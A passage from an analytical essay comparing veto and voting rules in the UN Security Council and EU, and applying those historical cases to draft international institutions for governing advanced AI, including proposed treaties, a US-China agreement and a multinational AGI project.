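| Syria: aid | Russia, sometimes China | Ally | Authorisation ends | Syrian consent | Four authorised crossings cut to none |
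| Ukraine | Russia | Own conduct | No order to withdraw | General Assembly; national sanctions | Wide condemnation; war continued |
| Strait of Hormuz | Russia, China | Fear of American force; partner | No UN support for escorts | Separate coalition talks | Little effect on the war |
| Gaza | United States | Ally | Fighting continues | Drafts the United States could accept | Council adopted American plans |
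| North Korea panel | Russia | Own arms trade | Panel ends | Team of eleven governments | Less neutral monitoring |
| Iran panel | Russia, China | Partner; legal dispute | Panel ends | American panel announced | No neutral monitoring |
| Western Sahara | Russia | Objection to autonomy plan | Mission ends | None so far | Observers leave |
| EU money for Ukraine | Hungary | Money; linkage | No payment | Threat to pay without Hungary | Most aid paid after delays |
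| EU sanctions on Russia | Hungary, Slovakia, France and others | Linkage; own industries | Sanctions lapse | Majority vote to freeze assets | Renewed, with names removed |
| EU taxes | Low-tax states and others | Own revenue; linkage | Old taxes stay | National taxes | Most proposals failed or shrank |
| Atomic energy plan of 1946 | Soviet Union | Own weapons programme | No control | Weaker agency in 1957 | Arms race |

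The blocking government's motive best explains whether a block ended in a bargain. Other members could satisfy a government that wanted money or an exemption, but they had nothing to offer Russia that would make it accept a judgment against its own invasion.

In each case, the governments that feared what would happen without an agreement had to make concessions. Western members of the Security Council did so over aid to Syria, and EU governments did so over the renewal of sanctions. The low-tax EU countries could wait because they did not fear going without an agreement.

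Majorities got around vetoes when they already controlled what they needed. European governments had their own money and held Russia's frozen assets, and the chemical weapons agency could investigate from outside Syria. But no majority controlled the territory of Ukraine or Syria.

### Why it was easier to buy off or bypass EU members

Hungary has about 2% of the EU's population and receives more from the EU budget than it pays in. The other governments could withhold that money without Hungary's consent, as they did while bargaining over the minimum tax. FIIA, a Finnish research institute, observes that Hungary repeatedly withdrew its vetoes when important member states pushed back hard. It adds that the EU offers so many chances to block decisions that the other members cannot overcome every threat.

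The other members could often go ahead without Hungary as well. In 2022 Hungary blocked the EU from leading a UN resolution on monitoring human rights in Russia, and the other 26 governments presented the text themselves, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Orban Is Gone. Now the EU Unanimity Rule Should Go Too* (2026).

The Security Council has no comparable hold over a permanent member. The United States and China together pay about two fifths of the UN's regular budget, so they can threaten the organisation's finances more easily than it can threaten theirs. Under Articles 5 and 6 of the Charter, the General Assembly can suspend or expel a member only if the Security Council recommends it, and a permanent member can veto the recommendation. In the EU, a government facing suspension under Article 7 has no vote on its own case, although one ally's veto can prevent the suspension.

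Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) gives a more general explanation. In his model, a state that can credibly act alone gets better terms from veto holders, because they prefer some influence over the action to none. The United States got better terms from Russia in 2013, when its threat of strikes led Russia to agree to the removal of Syria's chemical weapons. The EU's other 26 governments got better terms from Orbán by preparing to fund Ukraine themselves.

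The difference between the two institutions is one of degree. Permanent members of the Security Council have traded their vetoes for concessions. The Soviet Union blocked many applications for UN membership to get its own allies admitted, and on 14 December 1955 the Council recommended 16 new members as a package. Russia voted for sanctions on Iran in 2006 after securing an exemption for a reactor it was building. In the EU, France got a billionaire removed from the sanctions list in September 2026, and the other leaders did not try to outvote Belgium over the Russian assets. The blocking state's size and the importance of its interest therefore matter, in addition to the institution's rules.

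### A worked example

The earlier example with a 95% chance of acceptance showed the drawback of unanimity but not its benefit, which is that it helps block harmful proposals. Suppose each of five veto holders approves a good proposal with probability 0.95 and a harmful one with probability 0.5, independently of the others. All five then approve a good proposal with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and a harmful one with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

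| Rule | Good proposals that pass | Harmful proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 77% | 3% |
| Majority of five | 99.9% | 50% |
| All 27 must agree | 25% | Almost none |
| Majority of 27 | Almost all | 50% |

Whether majority voting or unanimity is better depends on the share of proposals that are harmful. If a harmful decision does as much damage as a good one does good, unanimity is better among five members only when more than about a third of proposals are harmful, and among 27 members only when more than about 60% are. Both thresholds would be much lower if one harmful decision could cause a war.

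Real governments do not vote independently. If Russia and China always voted together, and Britain, France and the United States voted as a second bloc, the Council would have two effective veto holders instead of five. They would pass about 90% of good proposals and 25% of harmful ones, so the veto would block fewer good proposals but also fewer harmful ones. If all five share an interest, harmful proposals pass half the time, as they would if a single state decided. The permanent members share an interest in any proposal that benefits them at everyone else's expense, and only the elected members could stop it, by withholding their votes.

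Shared interests can also make the outcome worse than the example suggests. A draft ordering Russia out of Ukraine had almost no chance of Russian approval, so the other four permanent members' likelihood of accepting it made little difference. A single persistent objector has a similar effect among the EU's 27 governments. If 26 governments each accept a proposal 99% of the time and one accepts it half the time, the proposal passes about 39% of the time. If the objector also accepted it 99% of the time, this would rise to 76%. The EU gained less than this when Orbán left office, because other governments then began to object.

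### The great-power defence of the veto

The strongest argument for the UN veto rests on two claims. Without the veto, the most powerful states would not join or would leave. If they did stay, a majority could use the Council against one of them, which might turn a dispute into a world war. Senator Connally made the first claim at San Francisco, when he told delegates that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his copy of the draft. Russia still defends the veto in similar terms. In October 2026 Anna Evstigneeva, its deputy ambassador to the UN, said the veto was a guarantee against new global threats and not a defect, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

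The record of membership supports the first claim, since no permanent member has ever left the UN. Japan, Germany and Italy left the League of Nations even though all three had held vetoes in its Council, so a veto was not enough to keep them. Japan's departure is better evidence for the claim, because Japan gave notice in March 1933, a month after the League's Assembly condemned its conduct in Manchuria under a procedure that did not count the votes of the parties to the dispute.

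Great powers have also stayed in bodies where they can be outvoted. Russia remains in the chemical weapons agency, although majorities there have repeatedly voted against it and its ally. The United States has left UNESCO twice and left the World Health Organization in January 2026, though mainly for reasons other than the voting rules. The veto probably matters most to membership when a body can order sanctions or war, and less when it can only investigate or criticise.

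The closest test of the second claim came in Korea, where the Soviet boycott of 1950 allowed the Council to support the South. By the end of that year, forces under the UN flag were fighting troops from the People's Republic of China, which did not hold China's seat and so had no vote on the decisions that led to the fighting. The war killed millions of people. However, China entered it more because of American troops near its border than because of the Council. The Soviet Union never repeated its boycott, which suggests that it valued being able to block the next such decision.

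No two states have fought an open war while both held permanent seats. The veto may have contributed to this, but nuclear weapons are an obvious alternative explanation, and nobody can separate their effects with only one history to study. The veto also does not stop permanent members from acting outside the Council, as Russia did in Ukraine and the United States did in Iraq and Iran.

A more modest version of the argument, which is easier to defend, is that the veto keeps the Council from giving orders that the world's strongest states would refuse to carry out. In February 2022, eleven members voted to order Russia out of Ukraine. Without a veto, the same eleven could then have imposed sanctions that bound every UN member. China and India, which had both abstained, would probably have ignored them. The Council would then have lost authority over the disputes in which it can still act, and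 Russia might have left.

That is a good reason for a veto over force and sanctions directed at a permanent member, but not for vetoing an inquiry into an ally's chemical attacks, a court for the victims of MH17 or the 60 membership applications that permanent members blocked. In Libya, a mandate to protect civilians ended in the overthrow of a government, which defenders of the full veto can cite as evidence that small steps lead to large ones. However, that mandate authorised force from the start, which an inquiry does not do.

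## Voting rules in proposed AI institutions

The UN's two new AI bodies can discuss and advise but can't give orders to governments, so no state has needed a veto over them. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended. The Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI, and officials say it should complement other efforts rather than centralise them, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

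The Security Council could make binding decisions about AI if it found a threat to international peace. The heads of two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the Council in September 2026. The briefing created no obligations, and any permanent member could veto a resolution that followed from it.

The United States and China agreed in September to discuss the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, according to both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected them to share ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still not public who would staff the channel or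 what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Each government can refuse what the other proposes. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

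The EU has gone furthest in making binding rules. It adopted its AI Act in 2024 mainly as single-market law, so ministers needed only a qualified majority. But the act excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and governments remain free to decide on those uses themselves.

### Three drafts with real powers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental tasks, would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. The book's website offers a treaty to prevent this, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed a similar agreement led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent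 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

The philosopher William MacAskill wants governments to build advanced AI together rather than ban it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes a project led by the United States and its allies. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people.

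The three drafts give the power to block to very different groups:

| Decision | Superintelligence treaty | US-China agreement | AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine business | Any eight of 15 council members | United States or China | United States |
| Enforcement | Any eight of 15 council members | United States or China | United States, or any four of nine founders |
| Changing the treaty | Any party | United States or China | United States, or any four of nine founders |

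### A treaty that lets a majority order inspections

The treaty on the book's website would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Governments would have to report planned runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could block those runs. The agency would also monitor every large cluster of AI chips.

*Article III* gives the agency a council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the Security Council always have seats, and a conference of all the parties elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each council member has one vote. A majority decides most questions, including whether to conduct a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site.

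Eight votes are therefore enough to order an inspection. The ten elected members could order one even if all five permanent members opposed it. Their ten votes would also be just enough for the two-thirds majority needed to appoint the agency's director general or to allow exceptions to the training limits. The United States and China would always take part in the council's debates, but neither could block its decisions alone. In this respect the treaty resembles Baruch's plan of 1946.

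Some clauses still let a small group obstruct the council, or a single state obstruct inspections. The council needs two thirds of its members present to do business, so any six could stop it by staying away, including the five permanent members and one elected member. Under Article X, the inspected state must also approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of inspectors governments have already approved, but the article has no provision for a government that approves nobody. Russia and China used a similar power in April 2026, when they rejected every expert proposed for the Iran sanctions panel.

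The treaty is also much harder to amend than the UN Charter. The council can adjust technical limits by majority vote, but an amendment to the treaty fails if any party rejects it, so even the smallest country in the treaty could block a change to the voting rules.

The treaty's introduction calls it an illustrative example with mechanisms "grounded in historical precedent". Its notes cite the agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons, where no state has a veto either. According to the preamble, the treaty can be stable only if each government can verify that all the others comply. A veto over inspections would make verification much harder.

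The draft superintelligence treaty is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention on one important point. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead by default, whereas under the draft it needs a majority to vote for it. Members that abstain to avoid offending the United States or China would therefore help to prevent an inspection.

### An agreement that the United States or China can block

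Scher and colleagues keep much of this treaty's structure but change who controls it. Their Article III creates an Executive Council that "initially consists of the United States of America and the People's Republic of China". All its "proactive" decisions need consensus, so either government can block a proposal alone. Each member can also veto any decision of the agreement's technical body, which would track chips, monitor their use and define the research to be banned.

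The veto also covers inspections. Article X requires the council's consensus for a challenge inspection, and the draft does not bar a council member from voting when the suspected site is on its own territory. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of a secret data centre within its borders. A finding of violation probably requires consensus too, although the draft does not define "proactive". The UN Charter, by contrast, requires a state to abstain from voting on some disputes to which it is a party, although states no longer comply.

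The researchers accept this because they think no agreement is viable without both countries, which lead the world in AI. They also want to meet each government's need for assurance while "sacrificing the smallest amount of autonomy". They argue that the coalition can change its rules faster with fewer governments to consult. They also expect consensus to protect the limits, because neither country could relax them alone under short-term pressure.

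Other parts of the agreement reduce the damage that vetoing an inspection would do. Inspectors could keep visiting declared data centres without a new vote each time. The United States and China would also run their own verification programmes using satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned. But a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project at an undeclared site, which outside inspectors could reach only with that government's agreement.

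The agreement is easier to change than the superintelligence treaty if the United States and China both support the change. Amendments take effect for every party once the Executive Council reaches consensus. Other governments can suggest changes, but the council need not adopt them. The researchers write that amendments "require substantial support from the parties", but under Article XIV the support of two governments would be enough.

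Their comparison with nuclear controls is also misleading. They say the council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", but the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such board. They presumably mean the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, where no state has a veto.

The director general can change a training limit at once when waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If the two governments disagree, the old limit returns, which favours whichever government wanted the looser rule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If the ban on research failed to slow this, after three years an unchanged limit would allow models as capable as those that had needed 27 times as much computation at the start. A veto on lowering the limit would therefore let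 AI advance under unchanged rules.

The council could later admit other states, though the draft leaves this to negotiation. It mentions the permanent members of the Security Council as countries that would join the agreement only if it suited their interests. Each new council member would get its own veto. If each member has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, as assumed earlier, two members would both accept it about 90% of the time, while five would all accept it about 77% of the time.

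### Using force without a vote

Both drafts avoid a veto on military action by letting each government decide for itself. If a party has "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules, it may take what the drafts call protective actions, including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. It should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, but it does not have to in an emergency.

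The researchers argue that the agreement needs this threat to deter cheating, and that stating it openly makes misuse less likely. They also believe no government would give up its right to act when it felt in danger. This belief is realistic, but it means the institution would not control the most dangerous decision in the treaty.

The drafts defend such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. As with the American attack on Iran, self-defence is hard to stretch to a programme that may become dangerous later. Parties to either agreement would have consented to some extent in advance by promising not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, but countries that had not joined would have made no such promise.

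The council reviews each attack afterwards. Under the superintelligence treaty, a majority could find that an American or Chinese strike was unjustified, but under the US-China agreement, the government that ordered the strike could probably veto such a finding.

### A project with an American majority

MacAskill's plan relies on shares instead of equal votes. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence with one another, and the other four are important to making advanced chips. Members would promise not to train the most advanced models outside the project. The project would divide its equity as follows:

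| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that obey the project's rules on training | 10% |
| Other governments, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% |

Votes depend on equity, but only countries can vote. Most decisions need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold, so it could make them alone. A permanent member of the Security Council has less power, because it can block a resolution alone but can't pass one alone.

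Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the principles it should follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any such decision alone, because everyone else together would have at most 48% of the votes. Any four of the nine founders could also block one, because six must agree. For example, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands could together stop the United States from releasing a model.

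MacAskill gives the United States a majority mainly because he thinks it would not join otherwise. In his view, the likely alternative is American dominance without any international control. A majority for one country also allows quicker decisions. The two-thirds rules are meant to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, which he fears could lead to a world dictatorship. He expects his project to be less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council than one run by the UN. He admits that it would have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict. China could join later but would not be a founder, because he assumes the United States would not agree to that.

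He also proposes physical limits on American power. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted files that make up a model, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Four founders could then stop the United States from using a model even if it ignored their votes.

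### How the United States could reach two thirds alone

The draft treaty in the appendix to MacAskill's plan contains a much weaker check. It requires two thirds of the vote share for major decisions, but it does not require the founders' agreement or include the switches or the divided encryption. MacAskill presents the treaty as a more detailed version of the same proposal, so he may have dropped these protections by accident. Without them, the distribution of votes matters much more.

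The treaty gives companies equity without votes and does not say whether their shares count towards the total. If they don't count, the American share of the votes depends on who buys the remaining 23%:

| Who holds the 23% | Equity with votes | American share of votes | Extra equity needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 100 points | 52% | 14.7 points |
| Half governments, half companies | 88.5 points | 58.8% | 7 points |
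| Companies only | 77 points | 67.5% | None |

If governments bought all of it, the United States would barely have enough votes to pass a major decision with the support of all eight other founders, who hold 15 points. If companies bought all of it, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes and could change the treaty, decide when to deploy a model or declare that another country had broken the rules without anyone else's support.

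This could happen even without any companies. The project would sell the 23% in stages, so nobody would hold it at first. If unsold shares do not vote, the United States would start with 67.5% of the votes and keep its two-thirds majority until other governments had bought more than 1% of the equity.

The treaty also does not specify how countries without a board seat would vote, which could further strengthen the American position. The project reserves 10% of its equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. But only countries with more than 1% of the investment sit on the board, and very few would reach that from their reserved share. If the other countries' shares did not count, the United States would have a two-thirds majority once companies held 12 of the 23 points.

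If companies' shares do count towards the total, they would work like votes against every major decision, and the United States would always need about 15 more points from other governments. The founders' test in the main plan avoids the problem under either reading, since the United States would still need the agreement of five other founders.

### Intelsat

MacAskill based his voting rules on Intelsat, an organisation that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

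For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members could not settle certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, within 60 days, the extra support needed fell to 8.5%. The United States could then go ahead without Europe if Canada, Australia and Japan all agreed, so the European members could delay these decisions but not permanently block them on their own.

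The United States could have built the system alone but wanted allies to share in it. It wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space and more influence in developing countries, which would have found a purely American system less attractive. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or let American companies build them. European governments considered threatening to launch a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted the American majority in return for access to the technology, some influence and a promise to renegotiate.

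The United States kept that promise. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40%, however much it used the system. Intelsat had reached every inhabited continent in time for the broadcast of the 1969 moon landing. Members made most of their early decisions unanimously, so the voting rules probably mattered more as a threat during negotiations than in actual votes.

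Intelsat is good evidence that close allies will accept an American majority if important decisions also need their support. It is much weaker evidence about rivals, because the Soviet Union set up its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. The United States also risked less by sharing control of satellites, because its armed forces had a separate network. Forethought acknowledges that the stakes and the military uses of AGI would be much greater, but argues that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites.

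The United States may no longer need the other founders' chips and engineers by the time they negotiate permanent arrangements. MacAskill's treaty promises those arrangements by 2045, or within five years of the first AGI if that comes sooner, so the United States could already have AGI when the negotiations take place.

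## What the cases predict for an AI institution

No government has adopted any of the three drafts, so evidence about how their voting rules would work has to come from older institutions. The table applies that evidence to five situations that would strain an AI institution. The predictions are inferences from the historical cases and the wording of the drafts, not published forecasts.

| Situation | Prediction | Closest cases | Support |
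|---|---|---|---|
| A leading AI state breaks a limit on training | It blocks every judgment it can, and stops only if someone has economic leverage over it | Ukraine, Iran, Suez | Strong |
| Its ally breaks the limit | It delays inspections and penalties, perhaps for years | Syria, North Korea, Gaza | Strong on delay, moderate on how long |
| The inspectors' mandate needs renewing | A state that dislikes their findings lets the mandate lapse | Panels on North Korea and Iran, Syria inquiry | Very strong if renewal needs consensus |
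| A member blocks a safety measure to win something else | The measure passes late and at a price | Hungary, Poland, France | Strong for EU members, moderate for great powers |
| A majority outvotes a leading AI state | The state refuses to comply, and nobody forces it | Russia after 2022, Hungary in 2015 | Strong on refusal, weak on whether it leaves |

### A leading state or its ally breaks a limit

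Suppose intelligence reports suggest that the United States or China is training a model above the agreed limit. Under the US-China agreement, the accused government could veto an inspection and probably a finding of violation. The agreement's technical body can order a pause in training, but any council member can veto its decisions, so the accused could apparently cancel an order against itself. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", although the council's only initial members would be the two governments most likely to accuse each other. In the AGI project, enforcement needs two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block it. Only the superintelligence treaty would allow a majority to rule against a leading state.

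Permanent members have used their vetoes in this way for decades. Britain and France did so over Suez in 1956, the United States over Panama in 1989, and Russia over Ukraine. Despite its veto, Britain withdrew from Egypt, largely because of American financial pressure.

In AI, the nearest equivalent to that pressure is control over the supply of chips. MacAskill's plan for Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold chips, or the machines that make them, if the United States tried to build AGI alone. He admits that such threats are far from likely today, but expects governments to act differently if they believe AGI is close. Supplier countries could make the same threats against a state that broke a training limit, and they would not need a vote to do so.

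If an ally broke the limit, its protector could use the same vetoes on its behalf, as Russia did for Syria and the United States for Israel. But unlike Assad's chemical weapons, which never threatened Russia, a superintelligence built by an ally could threaten its protector too, so China's treatment of North Korea is a closer comparison. China did not want a nuclear-armed neighbour, yet it took more than 13 years from the inspectors' first finding to vote for sanctions. A protector can also restrain its ally privately. Israel announced new aid routes within hours of a warning from Biden, and an ally that depended on American or Chinese chips would be just as exposed to such pressure.

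Under the superintelligence treaty, a majority could name the ally as a violator, demand that it give up AI hardware and call for sanctions, but could not order other governments to impose them. Similarly, the chemical weapons agency repeatedly named Syria as a violator but could not disarm it.

### The inspectors' mandate comes up for renewal

This prediction has the best historical support. In 2017 Russia's vetoes ended the inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria. Its vetoes also ended the panels on Mali in 2023 and North Korea in 2024. In 2026 Russia and China kept the Iran panel empty and then ended it.

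Neither the superintelligence treaty nor the US-China agreement puts an end date on its inspecting body, so neither body needs a renewal vote. But the US-China body could still stop working for other reasons. Its council needs consensus to adopt a budget and to appoint the director general, who serves a four-year term, renewable once. The draft has no provision for a term that ends before the two governments agree on a successor, or for a year without an agreed budget. The United States and China would also pay the whole regular budget at first. Either could therefore leave the inspectors without a director or money, much as the Iran sanctions committee had no chair for most of 2026.

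Better drafting could prevent most of this by keeping the old budget in force until the council adopts a new one, and keeping the director in office until a successor takes over. Under the superintelligence treaty, ten of the council's 15 members can appoint a director, and all the parties together adopt the budget. Majority rule has good precedent here, since the chemical weapons agency's members voted 99 to 27, over Russian opposition, to fund its new investigators.

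### A member blocks a safety measure to win an unrelated concession

Emergency cuts to training limits under the US-China agreement lapse after 30 days without the council's approval, so each one would create a deadline like the renewal dates for the EU's sanctions on Russia. China could ask for looser export controls on chips before agreeing to keep the lower limit, or the United States could ask for a trade concession. The government that was more afraid of the old limit returning would have to give up more.

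The EU cases strongly support the prediction that governments will try to trade their vetoes for concessions. They are less useful for predicting how such attempts would end, because the other EU members could withhold EU money from Hungary or go ahead without Hungary. Neither would work against China or the United States. Great powers do make such trades, as Russia did when it obtained an exemption for its Iranian reactor in 2006, but they have more to trade and are harder to pressure. With only two council members, each could also respond to a block by blocking something itself.

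In the AGI project, four of the nine founders would have to cooperate to block a major decision that the United States wanted. The United States could probably break up the group by satisfying one of them. Under the superintelligence treaty, no single state could hold up a new limit, though any party could hold up an amendment.

### A majority outvotes a leading AI state

A majority has already outvoted leading AI states at the UN. The General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted resolutions on military AI that the United States and Russia opposed, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolutions were not binding, so they are weak evidence of how the United States would treat a binding decision.

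Better evidence comes from states that lost binding votes. Hungary took none of the asylum seekers that an EU majority assigned to it in 2015, and Syria kept its chemical weapons after the chemical weapons agency suspended its voting rights. A state as powerful as China or the United States would have even less reason to obey. It is harder to predict whether such a state would leave. Russia has stayed in the chemical weapons agency despite repeatedly losing votes, but that agency cannot stop Russia from doing anything it considers vital.

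Both drafts that would ban superintelligence allow a state to leave with 12 months' notice. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires the departing state to hand over or disable all its large clusters of AI chips during those months. A government that left in order to train bigger models is unlikely to comply. North Korea, for example, expelled its inspectors when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the departing state did not comply, the draft would allow other governments to attack its data centres. Senator Connally's warning of 1945 would fully apply if that state had nuclear weapons, so other governments would be more likely to refuse to sell it chips than to attack.

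### Two defaults and whom they protect

In each of these situations, the effect of a veto depends on what happens while governments disagree. A veto protects the developer if AI development continues unless every government agrees to restrain it. If the rules instead forbid a dangerous step unless every government agrees to allow it, a veto protects the people the step could harm.

The US-China agreement contains both defaults. A veto on lowering a training limit protects the developer, because the existing limit stays in place. But according to Scher and colleagues, any training run that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Either country could stop the other's runs of that size by refusing to sign.

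The superintelligence treaty has a weaker default for the same runs. If its agency does not answer a report within 30 days, the run may go ahead, although the agency can extend that deadline. An agency without a director or enough staff might therefore let runs through by failing to reply.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until governments can put sufficient safety measures in place. The strength of this ban would depend on how many members must agree that the measures are sufficient. One cautious government could keep the ban in place if the decision had to be unanimous, but it could be outvoted if a majority were enough.

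The kill switches that MacAskill would give to all nine founders are a physical version of the second default. His plan does not specify whether one leader could use them alone. If one could, the project could run only while all nine founders tolerated it. Under his separate proposal to divide the encrypted model files, stopping the project would take four founders.

The worked example from earlier, with the same chances of accepting a safe step (0.95) and a dangerous one (0.5), can compare the two arrangements:

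| Who can stop the project | Safe steps stopped | Dangerous steps stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one founder | 37% | 99.8% |
| Any four founders | Less than 0.1% | 75% |

Letting any one founder switch off a step is much better at stopping dangerous steps, but it would also stop more than a third of the safe ones. That may be acceptable for the decision to build a superintelligence, but not for deciding whether hospitals may use a new diagnostic model. A founder could also threaten to use its switch in a trade dispute. A sensible design would therefore let a single founder stop only a small set of very dangerous steps.

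The switches also have to keep working after the countries that hold them fall out. MacAskill includes them in case the United States seizes the data centres once it has AGI. But half of the project's computing power would be on American territory, where American engineers could look for ways to disconnect the switches. The other founders would control the half in their own countries more reliably. China, India and every other non-founding country would have no switch.

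### How AI differs from the historical cases

Frontier AI is concentrated in very few countries. American companies and institutions control about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). This makes an American or Chinese veto more harmful than most vetoes in the historical cases, because the other governments cannot achieve much without the country that vetoed. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide. Denying France or Britain a veto, by contrast, would not make the agreement much less effective.

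The chip supply chain is also concentrated, which makes vetoes less harmful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that many steps in the chain involve only one to three companies. For the nuclear goods that exporting countries control jointly, the figure is between six and 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore restrict a violator's supplies without the institution's approval, just as European governments froze Russian assets without Hungary's approval. But this would not affect chips the violator had already installed.

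The same paper argues that governance can focus on the 5 to 10 largest AI companies. Private companies build most frontier AI, and a veto in an international body would not stop a government from regulating the companies on its own territory. But governments also use vetoes to protect their industries, as Greece did for its shipowners and Ireland for the multinationals it hosted. The EU could tolerate exempting some Greek gas shipments, but an exemption that allowed one AI company to exceed a training limit might defeat the purpose of the limit.

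The speed of AI development makes vetoes on restraint much more harmful. At the rate cited earlier, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability would fall by about 17% during a two-month delay like Hungary's block on the €90 billion loan, and by about 99% during a four-year deadlock like the one over EU energy taxes. These figures assume that research continues at its usual pace, which the ban on research is meant to prevent. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

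If the rules forbid dangerous steps by default, slow diplomacy delays the technology instead of the safeguards. The superintelligence treaty tries to make diplomats decide faster. Its council has 24 hours to reach consensus on a technical change, such as a new training limit, and if it fails, it decides by majority vote.

Vetoes over inspections do more harm when compliance is hard to verify by other means. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from far away, and the investigators of Syria's chemical attacks could work from outside the country. Governments can find large data centres with satellites, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a small team working on a new approach to AI might need only ordinary computers. If a veto kept inspectors away from such a team, it could stay completely hidden.

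*Treaty-Following AI* suggests another way to secure compliance, by designing AI agents to follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. This might reduce the need for inspections that governments find intrusive, but someone would still have to check that a government's agents worked this way.

Zaidi and Dafoe also identify a difference in motives. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more weapons add little to its security. They see no such point for AI, so a leading state may always have a reason to block limits. But the blocking governments in the historical cases expected to gain from what they were protecting. Stalin did not think that his own bomb would destroy the Soviet Union. If American and Chinese leaders both came to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, including them, they would have much less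 reason to veto a limit. Scher and colleagues rely on this change of view, but acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was concerned enough to stop.

### Whether nuclear comparisons mislead

Many researchers doubt that nuclear history can teach much about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use the analogy and collected the usual objections to it. Nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes quickly. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destructive power of atomic bombs was clear after Hiroshima.

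Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence and shows that governments have seriously considered radical proposals. It can also warn against particular mistakes, and even learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. An article published by CIRSD, an international policy centre, also answers the critics, arguing that the United States should apply its experience of nuclear governance by leading on AI governance without monopolising it.

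The reply is convincing for concepts and warnings, but a prediction also requires governments to face similar incentives under similar rules. The five predictions mostly meet this test because they depend on who can block a decision and what that government wants, and much of the evidence for them comes from aid convoys, loans and taxes, not nuclear weapons. Russia let the North Korea panel end because it disliked the panel's findings, and a government could object to data centre inspectors for the same reason.

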